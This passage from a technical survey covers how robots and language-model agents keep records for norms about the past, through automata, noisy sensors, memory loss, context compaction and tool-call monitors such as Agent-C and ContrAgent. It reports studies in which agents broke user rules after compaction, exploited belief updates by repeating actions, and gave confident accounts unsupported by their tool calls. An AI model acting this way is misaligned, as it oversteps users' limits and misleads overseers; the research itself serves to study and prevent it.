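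A planner can also ignore norms that don't currently apply. Krishnamoorthy (2019), in *A Computational Framework for Norm-Aware Reasoning in Autonomous Systems*, builds one small decision process for the task alone and another for each set of norms that can be active together. The robot switches between their policies as norms become active or lapse. If no more than two of ten one-bit norms are ever active together, this method needs at most 56 small models, the largest with 40,000 states, instead of one model with 10.24 million. On randomly generated problems, the combined policies earned only slightly less reward than a planner that considered all the norms at once.

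The method can trap a robot between two states because the policy for one set of norms sends it forward and the policy for the next set sends it back. When Krishnamoorthy's robot detects repeated moves, it switches to a precomputed model that includes both sets. If all the norms interact, the method needs the full model.

A robot that counted norm 2 as active only at the bedside would walk past the nurse at step 60 and have to turn back later. If it also stopped updating *unreported* while the norm was inactive, it would lose track of the breach. The monitor has to keep running even when a norm is inactive and the planner can safely ignore it.

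When a norm has a time limit, the agent can store elapsed time instead of past states. A window holding the last 20 ordinary states would have up to $10{,}000^{20} = 10^{80}$ possible values, while the countdown has 21. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies this idea to a logic with explicit time bounds, and finds that adding a memory of durations to the state is substantially more efficient than adding the whole sequence of visited states. A coarser clock that ticks every five steps needs only five values for a 20-step deadline, but the robot must treat the fourth tick as the deadline and so may have to finish up to four steps early.

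Coarser facts help most with the 30 patients. If the robot always visits them in the same order, it needs only 31 values, instead of a billion, to store how far it has got. But it then can't come back to a patient who was asleep. The monitor can instead keep all 30 bits and show the policy only the bit for the patient in front of the robot. A mask based on the full record still stops the robot from giving any patient a second tablet, since Varricchione and colleagues allow the mask to use facts that the agent cannot see. However, their proof that the agent can learn the best permitted policy assumes that the agent also learns over the mask's truth values. A robot that sees one bit at a time may waste trips to patients who have already had their tablet.

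### Norms that no finite record can hold

Some norms need more memory than any fixed number of bits can provide, such as the stricter version of norm 2, in which every opening needs its own report. Suppose an automaton with $k$ states could track this norm, and consider $k+1$ robots that have opened the cabinet alone $0, 1, \ldots, k$ times, respectively. The automaton must be in the same state for at least two robots, with $i$ and $j$ openings where $i < j$. After each makes $i$ reports, the automaton still cannot tell them apart, although the first owes nothing and the second owes $j - i$ reports.

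The same argument applies to any norm that compares two unbounded counts, such as "return as many trays as you took". Donnelly and colleagues give the example of $N$ occurrences of A followed by $N$ of B. A finite reward machine can check this pattern for any one value of $N$ but not for all values. Norms about individuals from an open-ended set cause a similar problem. To return a key to whoever lent it, a robot has to store only one name, but no finite list of states covers every possible lender.

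More powerful machines can express such norms. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a memory that releases the last item stored first. With a stack, a machine can count outstanding reports and can also check that a robot locks a series of doors in the reverse of the order it unlocked them in, which is impossible with a single count. Donnelly and colleagues store numbers and names in variables, and note that two counters are enough for a machine to carry out any computation.

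A norm with a short description can still be hard to learn. In one of Donnelly and colleagues' examples, the right action depends on whether a count has reached $M$. A finite machine needs about $M$ states to represent this norm, while their language needs one variable and one comparison. But a table still needs a separate entry for each value of the variable, and infinitely many entries if the variable is unbounded.

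A 200-step shift in the care home allows at most 200 openings, so a count from 0 to 200 is enough, which produces about 2 million augmented states. If outstanding reports carry over from one shift to the next, the designer has to set a limit. For example, the count could stop at three, after which only a member of staff can clear it. The count then needs only four values, but a robot with three or more unreported openings has to wait for someone to check the log.

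## Guarding against false, stale and misread records

All the update rules so far assume that the labels are correct, but real sensors make mistakes, and a record preserves them. A self-driving car that mistakes a neon sign for a red light brakes and then drives on, because it keeps no record of the error. But if a monitor wrongly detects an unattended opening, the error stays in the robot's record at every bedside it visits until something clears it.

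### How persistence magnifies an error

Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm on 0.1% of steps, independently of what happened before. A memoryless norm then gets the wrong verdict on one step in a thousand. The probability that a latch is wrongly set by the end of a 200-step shift is

$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 0.18,$$

and for a 1,000-step shift it is 0.63. Averaged over the 200 steps, the latch is wrong about 9% of the time, nearly a hundred times the sensor's own error rate.

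If violations are rare, most set latches are false. Suppose 2% of 200-step shifts contain a real violation and the monitor catches 90% of those. Out of 1,000 shifts, 18 end with a latch set by a real violation and about 178 with one set only by false alarms. An auditor who punished every robot with a set latch would therefore be wrong about 91% of the time.

This accumulation also appears in experiments. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) trained agents to fetch coffee and take it to an office on a small grid, with unreliable sensors for both places. Under the correct, hand-written reward machine, every step carried a small chance of a false jump to "task complete". Episodes could last 500 steps, but the software ended an episode once the estimated probability of a final state reached one half. Agents using a reward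 machine learned from the noisy data did better than agents using the correct one, because the learned machine moved towards its final state more slowly.

The learned constraint of Low and Kumar has a similar weakness, because it multiplies the probabilities that the individual steps were safe. If it gives each of the 200 steps in a blameless shift a 99.9% probability of being safe, it gives the whole shift only 82%. Training on labelled histories should push the probabilities for single steps closer to 1. But a designer who trains the network on short shifts and deploys it on long ones can expect the overall probability to fall even when nothing goes wrong.

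The simplest remedy is to check the sensor less often. A robot that opens the cabinet four times in a shift can violate norm 1 only on those four steps. If the monitor checks the camera only when the door opens, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per opening wrongly sets the latch in 0.4% of shifts, provided the door sensor works. Another option is to require two sensors to agree. If each has the error rates above and they fail independently, about 99% of set latches record real violations, but the monitor catches only 81% of violations instead of 90%. A power cut that disables both sensors at once would invalidate this calculation.

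Missed events are harder to correct than false alarms. If robot B reports an opening that the nurse was watching, the nurse can correct the record. If the monitor misses an opening, the robot has nothing to report, and a few steps later nothing in the environment shows that it happened.

### False records

A camera that looks at the cabinet through a doorway may be wrong far more than once in a thousand openings. The simplest design treats each reading as correct and stores one automaton state. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, point out that one wrong label then carries over into every later state. In one of their tests, a simulated car had to fetch a package without running a red light, but its only camera faced forwards. The car's record could not represent "may have run a red light", so the car often reversed through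 the junction, where it could not see the light.

The alternative is to store a probability for each automaton state. Li and colleagues prove that a task with uncertain labels is equivalent to a partially observable decision process whose hidden state includes the automaton's state. So a belief state helps with norms about the past, as long as it includes probabilities for the record as well as for the trays and doors.

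Norm 2 has two automaton states, so a single number is enough. Let $b_t$ be the probability that robot B owes a report after step $t$. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the step contained an unattended opening, and $q_t$ the probability that it contained a report. If the two labels are independent of each other and of the earlier state, the update rule becomes

$$b_t = p_t + (1-p_t)(1-q_t)\,b_{t-1}.$$

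With certain labels, where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are 0 or 1, this is the old rule with priority for setting.

The probabilities come from Bayes' rule. Suppose that 5% of openings are unattended, that the camera shows nobody in 90% of these, and that it also shows nobody in 10% of attended openings. If robot B opens the cabinet and the camera shows nobody, the probability that the robot was alone is

$$p_{40} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32.$$

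The reading is probably wrong, because attended openings are much more common. At step 60, the robot reports to someone in a nurse's uniform, who is a nurse with probability 0.8.

| Step | What happens | $p_t$ | $q_t$ | $b_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | Nothing so far | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | Opens the cabinet, camera shows nobody | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 41–59 | Walks down the corridor | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
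| 60 | Reports to someone in uniform | 0 | 0.8 | 0.064 |

In the earlier example, a dose was worth 10 points if given at once or 8.1 after a detour to a nurse, and a breach of norm 2 carried a penalty of 50. Handing over the medicine immediately is now worth $10 - 50b$, so the detour is better whenever $b$ exceeds 0.038. At 0.064 the robot should still look for another nurse. A robot that rounded $b$ to the nearest whole number would have decided at step 40 that it had no outstanding obligation.

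Rounding with a fixed threshold can fail completely. When Parac and colleagues tested it with sensors whose detections were right 80% of the time, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every detection, so the agent learned nothing. Using the belief directly avoids the threshold, but the robot then has to act on doubts that a yes-or-no record would leave out. With the camera above, an opening that looks attended still has a 0.6% chance of having been unattended. After seven such openings, $b$ reaches 0.040 and the robot leaves to report, although the camera showed a nurse every time. A table of states is also no longer enough, because $b$ can take any value between 0 and 1. Parac and colleagues moved from tables to neural networks partly for this reason.

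### When errors repeat

The update assumes that each label is new evidence. Suppose robot B reports a second time to the same person in uniform. The rule multiplies $b$ by 0.2 again and gives 0.013, which is low enough to hand over the medicine. But if the person is a visitor in a costume, the second report is as worthless as the first, and the true probability is still 0.064.

Li and colleagues found agents that exploited this mistake. One had to dig up gold and bring it to a depot, but could not tell gold from worthless pyrite. If it gave a square a 30% chance of holding gold, digging there twice raised its belief to 51%, and digging $k$ times raised it to $1 - 0.7^k$, so it learned to dig in the same place repeatedly. Another agent, which had to leave a house only when the kitchen was clean, often waited in the hall until it believed the chores were done. Parac and colleagues show the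 same drift, from 0.65 to 0.96 after two further readings in the same place, but report little practical effect. They trained their agents on rewards computed from the belief, which could hide the problem, so Li and colleagues' gold-digging result seems the better guide to the risk.

For norm 2, the designer can count only the first report to each person. That works when someone can say in advance which errors will occur together. For other cases, Li and colleagues train a network to estimate the automaton's state from the whole history, so that it can learn which readings repeat the same error. Agents with this network did about as well as agents that saw the true labels. Training took 2,000 episodes per environment, each labelled with the true automaton states. If 2% of shifts contain a violation, 2,000 shifts provide only 40 examples, and someone has to establish what happened in all 2,000.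 Li and colleagues also warn that the estimates may be poor for transitions that rarely occur, and violations should be rare.

Parac and colleagues also learned the automaton itself from noisy labels. Their method draws several possible clean histories from each noisy one, then looks for a small automaton that explains most of them. When detections were right 90% of the time, agents did about as well as with a hand-written automaton, while a method that assumed the labels were correct did much worse. In these tests, only the sensor for the first part of the task was noisy, or two sensors where the task could start in two ways. When detections were right 80% of the time, agents could still learn to visit three places in order, but they did worse with four and mostly failed with five. At that accuracy, all five detections are right only about a third of the time.

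A false record can also interfere with other norms. If robot B wrongly believes that it owes a report, and another norm requires it to give a patient insulin at once, it faces a conflict between obligations that were in fact compatible. Kasenberg and Scheutz note that in standard deontic logic such a conflict implies that everything is obligatory. They prevent this by assigning weights to norms, which lets the robot drop the duty with the smaller weight. A robot with a false record would therefore still give the insulin if that norm has the larger weight.

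### Missing records

Suppose the cabinet's camera and door sensor fail between steps 30 and 50, and robot B opens the cabinet at step 40. The monitor has no entry for the opening, but it may still work out what happened, because robot B later has a tray that it could only have taken from the cabinet. If the nurses' badges show that they were all elsewhere at the time, the monitor can infer a breach of norm 1.

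Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, automate this kind of inference. In their example, a norm forbids robots to enter occupied offices, and cameras cover only some of the corridors between offices. The monitor detects a robot leaving office A through a watched corridor. The robot was in office E one step earlier, so it must have moved from E to A while A was occupied. The monitor can sometimes establish that a robot broke the norm without establishing which move broke it. Similarly, the badges might show that robot B had no nurse with it but not which of two cabinets it opened.

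In simulations with up to 500 offices and cameras in 40% of the corridors, a monitor that used only the moves it saw detected 31% of violations. When it also reconstructed unseen moves, it identified 40%, and it detected another 12% without determining which forbidden move was made. These figures come from a fast approximate search. A full search takes exponential time, and in small buildings it did hardly any better. Both searches assume that actions have predictable effects and that only the robots change the world. If a nurse had handed the tray to robot B, the inference about the cabinet would be wrong.

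Their monitor also carries facts forward only if it sees every robot's action. If it misses even one, it keeps only what the observed actions guarantee and marks everything else as unknown. This suits facts that an unseen action can change, such as "robot B is in the corridor", but it would be a mistake for "robot B opened the cabinet alone at step 40", which no later event can change. The bit *unreported* is an intermediate case, since an unseen report could have cleared it.

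A monitor should not count what it cannot reconstruct as compliance. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) defines a monitor by the questions it can answer about each state. The monitor cannot distinguish two histories that give the same answers at every step. It returns "violated" if every history it cannot distinguish from the actual one breaks the norm, "obeyed" if none does, and "undefined" otherwise. For a cabinet with no working sensors, the verdict on norm 1 is "undefined". A yes-or-no record would say "not violated", and a reader could not tell whether the shift was free of violations or the camera was broken.

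An auditor may still need a norm that always gets a definite verdict. Alechina and colleagues obtain one by weakening the original. For any condition $\varphi$, let $\varphi^-$ be true when the monitor's answers guarantee $\varphi$, and $\varphi^+$ when they leave $\varphi$ possible. A prohibition on $\varphi$ that starts with a condition $c$ and ends with an event $d$ changes as follows:

$$(c,\ P(\varphi),\ d) \;\longrightarrow\; (c^-,\ P(\varphi^-),\ d^+).$$

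The new prohibition starts only if $c$ certainly held, covers only what was certainly $\varphi$, and ends as soon as $d$ might have happened. For example, if a road has a limit of 60 miles per hour but its camera only detects speeds above 70, the new prohibition would require drivers to stay at or below 70. Alechina and colleagues prove that whoever violates this weaker norm has also violated the original, and that no other norm with this property detects more violations. The computation can take exponential time, which is tolerable for short norms.

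For norm 2, the weaker version counts only openings at which the camera had a clear view and nobody was there, and it treats any conversation with a possible nurse as a report. It never penalizes a robot unfairly, but it also never penalizes an opening made while the lens was dirty, so a robot that learns from penalties may come to prefer a dirty lens.

The robot's own decisions call for the opposite adjustment, $(c^+, P(\varphi^+), d^-)$. It then treats any opening that might have been unattended as one it must report, and it is released only when a report is certain. By the same reasoning in reverse, a robot that obeys this stricter norm also obeys norm 2, though it will make needless trips to the nurses' station. Using one approximation for both purposes would mean either punishing robots on suspicion or letting them hand out medicine based on a doubtful report.

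### Stale records

A record can go out of date before the robot reads it. Suppose robot B reports at step 60 in a part of the building with no network link. At step 90 the monitor's entry still shows no report. The nurse could confirm the report by touching a badge to the robot, and the robot would store a dated receipt and send it when the link returns. This takes some of the nurse's time, and the receipt has to be hard to forge because the robot benefits from having one. The entry should also show when the monitor last heard from the robot, so that no one mistakes "no report as of step 55" for "no report".

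Records also go stale when the norm changes. If the care home decides during the shift that a nurse watching by video counts as present, and applies this to earlier openings, the monitor has to judge those openings again. To do so, it needs the evidence behind each entry, such as the camera image and the list of open video calls. Storing hours of images from patients' corridors raises privacy problems that storing a single bit does not.

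What a name refers to can also change. "The night nurse" is a different person the next night, and "cabinet 2" may be a different cabinet after a renovation. If a technician replaces robot B with a new machine and gives it the old name, the new robot inherits the old one's debt. Permanent serial numbers and staff numbers prevent this, but people find them harder to read, and the list that matches them to names can go out of date.

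Recomputing the record from an event log catches many of these faults. The monitor starts from the value at the beginning of the shift, applies the update rule to every logged step, and compares the result with the stored bit. A difference points to a lost update or a damaged memory cell. Recomputing 200 steps takes a computer almost no time. However, recomputation repeats any error in the log. If the camera missed the nurse at step 40, the recomputed record will be as false as the stored one unless someone corrects that step's label first.

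### Misread records

A robot can also act wrongly on a true, up-to-date record, for example by taking "violated" to mean "no longer binding". Some formal definitions include this reading. Under the definition of Alechina and colleagues, an obligation or prohibition lapses immediately after its violation, unless its triggering condition holds again. For norm 2, this would have the same effect as the deadline reset, which lets robot B avoid its report by breaking the norm once. The lapse is harmless for a speed limit on one stretch of road, because the next trip triggers the limit again. Keeping separate fields for the breach and the current duty prevents the confusion, but each field needs its own update rule.

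An agent may also mistake another agent's act for its own. If the monitor broadcasts "cabinet opened alone at step 40" to all robots, robot A may report an opening that it did not make, or robot B may assume that the message is about robot A. The monitor can prevent this by sending each robot only its own bit, but a camera may be unable to tell two robots of the same model apart. In that case, the safest course is for both to report, which wastes one trip. The mistake can also arise when a technician restores robot A's software from a copy of robot B's memory, because this copies *unreported* too. Robot A should therefore check at startup that the serial number in its records matches its own.

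A robot may also mistake a record of a past violation for a current prohibition. Robot B's entry records that it violated norm 1 by opening cabinet 2 while alone. A robot that reads this as "do not open cabinet 2" will refuse to fetch medicine even with a nurse beside it. Giving the policy only the bit *unreported* avoids this mistake, but the robot then cannot explain by itself why it is withholding medicine, so the monitor has to supply the explanation if a nurse asks.

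A neural network can also misread a record because it learns what an input means only from training. If an engineer later changes the monitor so that 1 means "nothing owed" instead of "report owed", the network will withhold medicine exactly when the robot is allowed to hand it out. A short start-up test that checks whether the robot chooses the right action for each value of the bit would catch this.

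### Recovering from memory loss

Sometimes the record disappears, for instance when the robot's computer restarts. In *Memory-Loss Resilient Controller Design for Temporal Logic Constraints*, Abate, Stuckey and colleagues (2020) propose controllers that choose each action from the last $n$ states of the world rather than from a stored automaton state. After a memory loss, such a controller has all the information it needs again within $n-1$ steps. The designer still uses an automaton beforehand to work out which actions are safe after each sequence of $n$ states.

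This loses nothing if the last $n$ labels alone determine the automaton's state in every history that hasn't already broken the norm. Abate and colleagues call such an automaton *$n$-step invertible*. The rule about the water tank's valve qualifies because it depends only on the last few steps.

They tested the idea on a robot that had to avoid obstacles and spend two consecutive steps refuelling in every eight. Its automaton had 16 states and was 7-step invertible. The robot had 200 possible combinations of position and direction, of which 136 were free of obstacles. With a window of one state, the controller could guarantee compliance from only 62 combinations, all in the refuelling area or one step away from it, because it had to assume that it had not refuelled recently. With two states it could guarantee compliance from 123 combinations, and with three, from 134. A shorter window lets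 the controller recover faster from memory loss but makes the robot more cautious. There is no general guarantee of compliance while the window refills, although the real robot kept to its rules through two deliberate memory losses in a three-minute drive.

Norm 2 does not have an invertible automaton, because any number of uneventful steps leaves "nothing owed" and "report owed" unchanged. The same is true of any latch. A robot that has lost *unreported* and cannot reach the monitor should assume the worst, as the refuelling robot did with its short window. It starts again in "report owed" and tells the first nurse it meets that it has lost its record. At worst, it makes a needless detour.

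The safe assumption differs for each record and can have serious drawbacks. After a restart, a robot that hands out one sleeping tablet per patient has to assume that everyone has had theirs, so any patient who hasn't must wait until a nurse checks.

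## Keeping the record in language-model agents

A robot loses its memory only by accident, when its computer restarts, but many language-model agents routinely discard part of theirs. In such an agent, a large language model picks each action by writing a *tool call*, a structured request such as "open cabinet 2", which the surrounding software, the *harness*, carries out. Suppose a language model controls the care home's robot B through three tools, which open the cabinet, report to a nurse and hand out medicine. Whether robot B still has its record at the bedside then depends on the text the harness sends the model at step 90.

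### Where the agent keeps its past

The model retains nothing from one call to the next. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent's cycle formally. The harness sends the model the text so far, and the model writes a tool call. The harness runs the tool and appends the call and the tool's output to the text it sends next. This text is the agent's state and, as long as it is complete, also the full history, so every norm about the past is memoryless over it. For example, at step 90 the model could read that it opened the cabinet at step 40 with no nurse present.

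The text can't grow forever, because a model accepts only a limited amount of input, its *context window*. Models also tend to use their input less well as it gets longer, an effect known as context rot. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), context rot pushes agents to shorten the text before the window is full.

Part of the past then has to be kept another way. A summary can replace the older text, or the agent can write notes to a file and reread them later. A database outside the agent, such as the ward's monitor, can hold entries that the agent reads through a tool or never reads.

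### How compaction works

*Compaction* replaces the earlier part of a session with a shorter summary. A typical harness does this in four steps:

1. It counts the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the session and compares the total with a limit.
2. If the total exceeds the limit, it sends the older text to a model, often the one doing the task, with an instruction to summarise it.
3. It removes the older text from the agent's input and puts the summary in its place.
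4. The session continues, and the next compaction summarises this summary together with everything that has happened since.

*Context Compaction Theory* points out that information discarded in a compaction does not reach the model later in the session. Compaction is therefore an update rule for the agent's state, but nobody has written the rule down, and a model selects what to keep each time. A useful summary of robot B's shift might be "fetched six trays from cabinet 2, four patients left to visit". This is enough for the robot to finish its round, but it omits that the robot was alone at the cabinet.

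Summaries seem to preserve the task better than the rules for doing it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that an agent's goal and progress survive compaction because the agent can reread its files, whereas the rules exist only in the session text. On average, about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. This loss hardly shows in task performance. For two models with million-token context windows, moving the compaction limit anywhere between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens made no meaningful difference to their scores. An agent that has lost most of its rules can therefore still get full marks on a benchmark that scores only the finished work.

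*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) finds that compaction can drop users' side constraints, which are limits on how the agent may do a task. The agent may then take actions the user explicitly forbade or skip a check the user required.

### Breaking a rule after one summary

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that losing a rule changes an agent's behaviour. Each test session begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. A long series of harmless tasks follows, and then a request that the agent can fulfil only by breaking the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks the resulting tool call, for instance by looking at the recipient's address, so scoring doesn't rely on another model.

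The main experiment had 1,323 sessions, covering seven models, nine tasks and seven conditions with three repetitions each. Some of the conditions involved deliberate attacks. The three that matter for accidental loss had 189 sessions each:

| Condition | Sessions in which the agent broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Full text, including the rule | 0% |
| One compaction of text that included the rule | 30% |
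| No rule given at all | 47% |

So one compaction moved the agents' violation rate almost two thirds of the way to the rate without the rule. Violation rates after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a higher rate after compaction than without any rule (59% against 37%), but the difference is six sessions out of 27 per condition and may be due to chance.

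Whether the agent breaks the rule depends on whether the rule is still in the summary. Three other models checked the summaries from 81 of the compacted sessions and found, by majority vote, that the rule had survived in 18. The agent never broke the rule in those sessions, but it did in 40% of the other 63. Chen also edited summaries by hand for GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of sessions when it was removed from the summary and in none when it was put back. An uncompressed session of 5,900 tokens also produced no violations, so length alone was not the cause.

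A model that writes good summaries can look more obedient than it is. In a smaller test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of sessions when working from its own summaries and 53% when working from DeepSeek's. But the rate with DeepSeek's summaries still ranged from 33% to 93% across acting models, so Chen goes somewhat too far in concluding that the summariser drives the failure and not the agent.

The kind of rule matters even more. Five of the tasks used arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit of $100 or a ban on emails in languages other than English, and compaction raised violations of these by 50 percentage points. The other four used norms that models learn in training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, and violations rose by only 6 points. A model doesn't need the rule in its context to refuse what it was already trained to refuse. Norm 2 belongs with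 the company policies, since a model would not learn from its general training that this care home wants a report before the next dose.

The 30% figure depends partly on the tight word limit Chen set for the summaries. With 300 words available, 88% of rules survived and agents broke them in 7% of sessions. With 15 words, 23% survived and the violation rate was 28%. Repeated compaction raised the rate, which reached 78% after four rounds. The method of shortening also mattered. Keeping only the most recent text led to violations in 38% of sessions, while always keeping the oldest turn, which contained the rule, led to none. That method would not help robot B, whose breach happens in the middle of the shift.

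### Five rounds of halving

Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, measured how many rules remain in the text itself. They took 20 sets of instructions that developers had written for their agents and published on GitHub, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 shorten each set by half, five times in a row. They told the model to keep every safety rule word for word, but only 53% of the safety rules remained after one round and 10% after five.

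Five halvings leave about 3% of the original text, so perfect retention was probably impossible by the end. The first round is better evidence, because there was room for half the text and safety rules make up only about an eighth of the items in such files. The model still lost almost half of the safety rules, while keeping 83% of the step-by-step procedures. Three other language models kept between 45% and 52% of the safety rules, so the problem is not limited to one model.

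The test counted a rule as preserved if its key words remained. Human annotators were stricter, because a rule can keep its key words but lose the qualifier that made it usable. However, an agent can still act correctly when a rule is lost from the text. In 200 medical scenarios, a compacted policy retained 81% of the safety statements, and the agent acted correctly in 92.5% of cases, compared with 96.5% under the full policy. This fits Chen's finding about norms that models have already learned in training, since the training data presumably covered drug allergies.

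As a remedy, Zerhoudi and colleagues propose sorting the text before shortening it. A classifier labels each line as a constraint, a procedure, a belief, a preference or a past event. The method keeps constraints and procedures word for word, shortens beliefs and preferences, and reduces past events to a placeholder. After five rounds of shortening, 96% of constraints remained.

For a contrary-to-duty obligation, however, this sorting could be wrong. The scheme keeps "Report an unattended opening before handing out medicine" because it is a constraint, but allows "Opened cabinet 2 alone at step 40" to be discarded because it is a past event. Robot B would then arrive at the bedside still remembering norm 2 but with no reason to think that it applied.

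Their preferred classifier might avoid this. It labels a line as a constraint if removing the line could make some action unsafe, so it can label "the patient is allergic to penicillin" as a constraint although the sentence forbids nothing. By the same test, an unreported breach should count as a constraint until the robot reports it. But the classifier labels each line only once, when the line enters the store, and Zerhoudi and colleagues note that lines whose status depends on the session need a classifier that runs continuously. Their classifier also recognised only 90% of constraints phrased as plain statements, which is how an agent would naturally record a breach.

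### Forgetting with the rule still in view

An agent can stop following a rule even if nobody removes it from the text. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials with 12 models and no compaction. In each trial, a model helped debug a web application. At the second turn, it read a policy file with eight rules about the format of its answers. Three were requirements, such as including the incident number in every response, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. At a turn between the 5th and the 25th, the user asked for a long report on the incident, and a program checked the report against all eight rules.

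In the main result, compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with requirements held at 100%. These figures come from one model, Mistral Large 3, and one rule of each kind, the ban on bullet points and the requirement to include the incident number. Of the 30 reports at each turn, 22 complied with the ban at turn 5, 10 at turn 16 and 6 at turn 25.

The same model obeyed most of the other prohibitions much more reliably. At turn 16 it obeyed the ban on first-person words in every report, the ban on the word "however" in 97% and the ban on headings in 93%. Compliance with the ban on code blocks fell to 77% at turn 16 and 53% at turn 25. Gemma 4 31B obeyed almost every rule at every turn. Models sometimes broke requirements too. Qwen 3.5 left out a required closing phrase in more than half of its reports from turn 5 onwards. The study therefore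 shows that some models obey some prohibitions less often in later turns, which is a weaker claim than the one in its title. All the rules concerned formatting, and it remains untested whether compliance with a ban on disclosing passwords declines in the same way.

Gamage's explanation is that a model that meets a requirement leaves an example in the session text for later answers to copy, whereas a model that obeys a prohibition leaves nothing to copy while the original rule gets further away. Copying can also work against the agent once it has broken a rule. If it uses a prohibited bulleted list at turn 10, the list is still in the text at turn 16, and the next answer may copy it. Gamage acknowledges that this may have inflated the measured decline.

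This could lead an agent like robot B to misread its record in a new way. The full text of the shift includes the unattended opening, but only as another successful tool call, not marked as a breach. A model that imitates its own history could take it as the usual way to fetch medicine. Because the session text doesn't label which events broke a rule, the model has to work that out again each time it reads the text.

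### From lost rules to lost records

All three studies measure the loss of rules. None tests whether an agent that has broken a rule still acts as one that has broken it after the session is compacted. The results apply to records only by analogy, and a record could survive compaction better or worse than a rule does. A summary is meant to preserve what the agent has done, so it may mention the opening as part of the robot's progress. But it may leave out the detail that matters, that no nurse was there, because that detail doesn't help with the next delivery.

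Losing the record is also harder to repair than losing the rule. If a summary drops norm 2, the harness can reload it from the care home's policy document, but a dropped breach can be recovered only if someone kept a log. Robot B needs both the rule and the record to follow norm 2. Suppose, for illustration, that the record survived one compaction as often as the safety rules did in the halving test, 53% of the time, and independently of the rule. Robot B would then have both after 28% of compactions.

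An agent's own account of the session is a poor substitute for a log. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) had three models answer questions about where certain functions and classes were in 16 software projects, whose files the models could list and read. A program then checked whether every name, path and number in an answer had appeared in a tool's output. With an ordinary prompt, the two larger models answered about half of the questions correctly, but none of their correct answers passed the check. These answers apparently came at least partly from what the models had learned in training.

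The check is strict, since a single unmatched name fails it, and it concerns the source of an answer, not a confession. It still shows that a correct and confident statement can have little basis in what the agent did during the session. If robot B tells the night nurse at step 150 that it has reported everything, someone should compare that claim with its tool calls.

### Agent-C

Several groups have moved the history out of the model. A monitor between the model and its tools stores every call and checks each new one before the harness runs it. Compaction can't affect this copy because the monitor never summarises it.

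Kamath and colleagues call their monitor Agent-C. Its specification language has five basic predicates (Before, After, Seq, Forall and Exists), which software translates into first-order logic. The monitor stores a trace of tool calls. Each entry contains the tool's name, its inputs and output, and selected facts about the tools' state just before the call. When the model proposes a call, a solver checks whether the trace with this call added could still continue in a way that satisfies all the rules. If not, the monitor rejects the call and has the model generate another.

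One of their policies protects customers of an online shop. Before the agent looks up an order, it must have successfully looked up the customer by email, and that customer must own the order. The monitor uses the stored outputs to check ownership. If it stored only the names of the tools, someone could log in as one customer and read another's order.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service tasks, 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. With ordinary customers and no monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93% of the shop tasks and 70% of the airline tasks. Agent-C raised both to 100%. The share of tasks completed within the policy rose slightly, from 77% to 80% for the shop and from 42% to 44% for the airline. A weaker model, Qwen3-32B, improved much more on the shop tasks, from 26% to 53%.

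The 100% follows from the design, because the monitor doesn't let a forbidden call through. It confirms that the software works, but it isn't evidence that the formal rules capture everything in the written policy. Agent-C also increased the average time Qwen3-32B took on an ordinary task by 44%, from 333 to 480 seconds across both settings.

A Before rule alone would not enforce Norm 2 in this language. It can require a report before every handout, but any earlier report satisfies it, so a morning report would cover an afternoon breach. This is again the difference between "once" and "since". The simplest fix is to have one of the tools maintain the bit *unreported* and have the rule check it, which Agent-C allows because its rules can refer to tool states.

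### ContrAgent

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present a monitor named ContrAgent that is closer to the automata used for robots. Each rule is a *contract* with two parts, both written in temporal logic over finite histories. The assumption describes what the environment must provide, and the guarantee describes what the agent must then do. For norm 2, the assumption could be that the nurses' badges report their positions correctly. The guarantee, with $o$ for an unattended opening, $r$ for a report and $m$ for a handout, could be

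$$\mathsf{G}\Bigl(o \to \bigl((\neg m \;\mathcal{U}\; r) \lor \mathsf{G}\,\neg m\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $\mathsf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathcal{U}$ "until". After any unattended opening, the robot hands out nothing until it reports, or hands out nothing at all. Each tool call occupies its own position in the history, so an opening and a report can never tie. Separating the two parts also helps afterwards, because the monitor can distinguish a failure of the badge system from a violation by the robot.

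ContrAgent stores the history of events, a set of named facts such as the caller's identity, and counters such as the number of refunds so far. For each contract, it keeps the part of the formula that the agent still has to satisfy and updates this after every event instead of searching the history each time, so the work per call doesn't grow with the session's length. In one example, a contract requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. If the agent gets approval and then proposes a refund of $50, the monitor blocks it because it exceeds the limit.

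When the monitor blocks a call, it also gives the model the reason and the step to take first, such as checking the policy before issuing the refund. If a contract requires a particular follow-up action, the monitor can prompt the agent as soon as the duty arises.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on tasks from seven fields, including banking, healthcare and hotels. A written procedure permits some of the customers' requests and forbids others. The agent ran on the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks per field:

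| Method | Permitted requests completed | Forbidden requests refused | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
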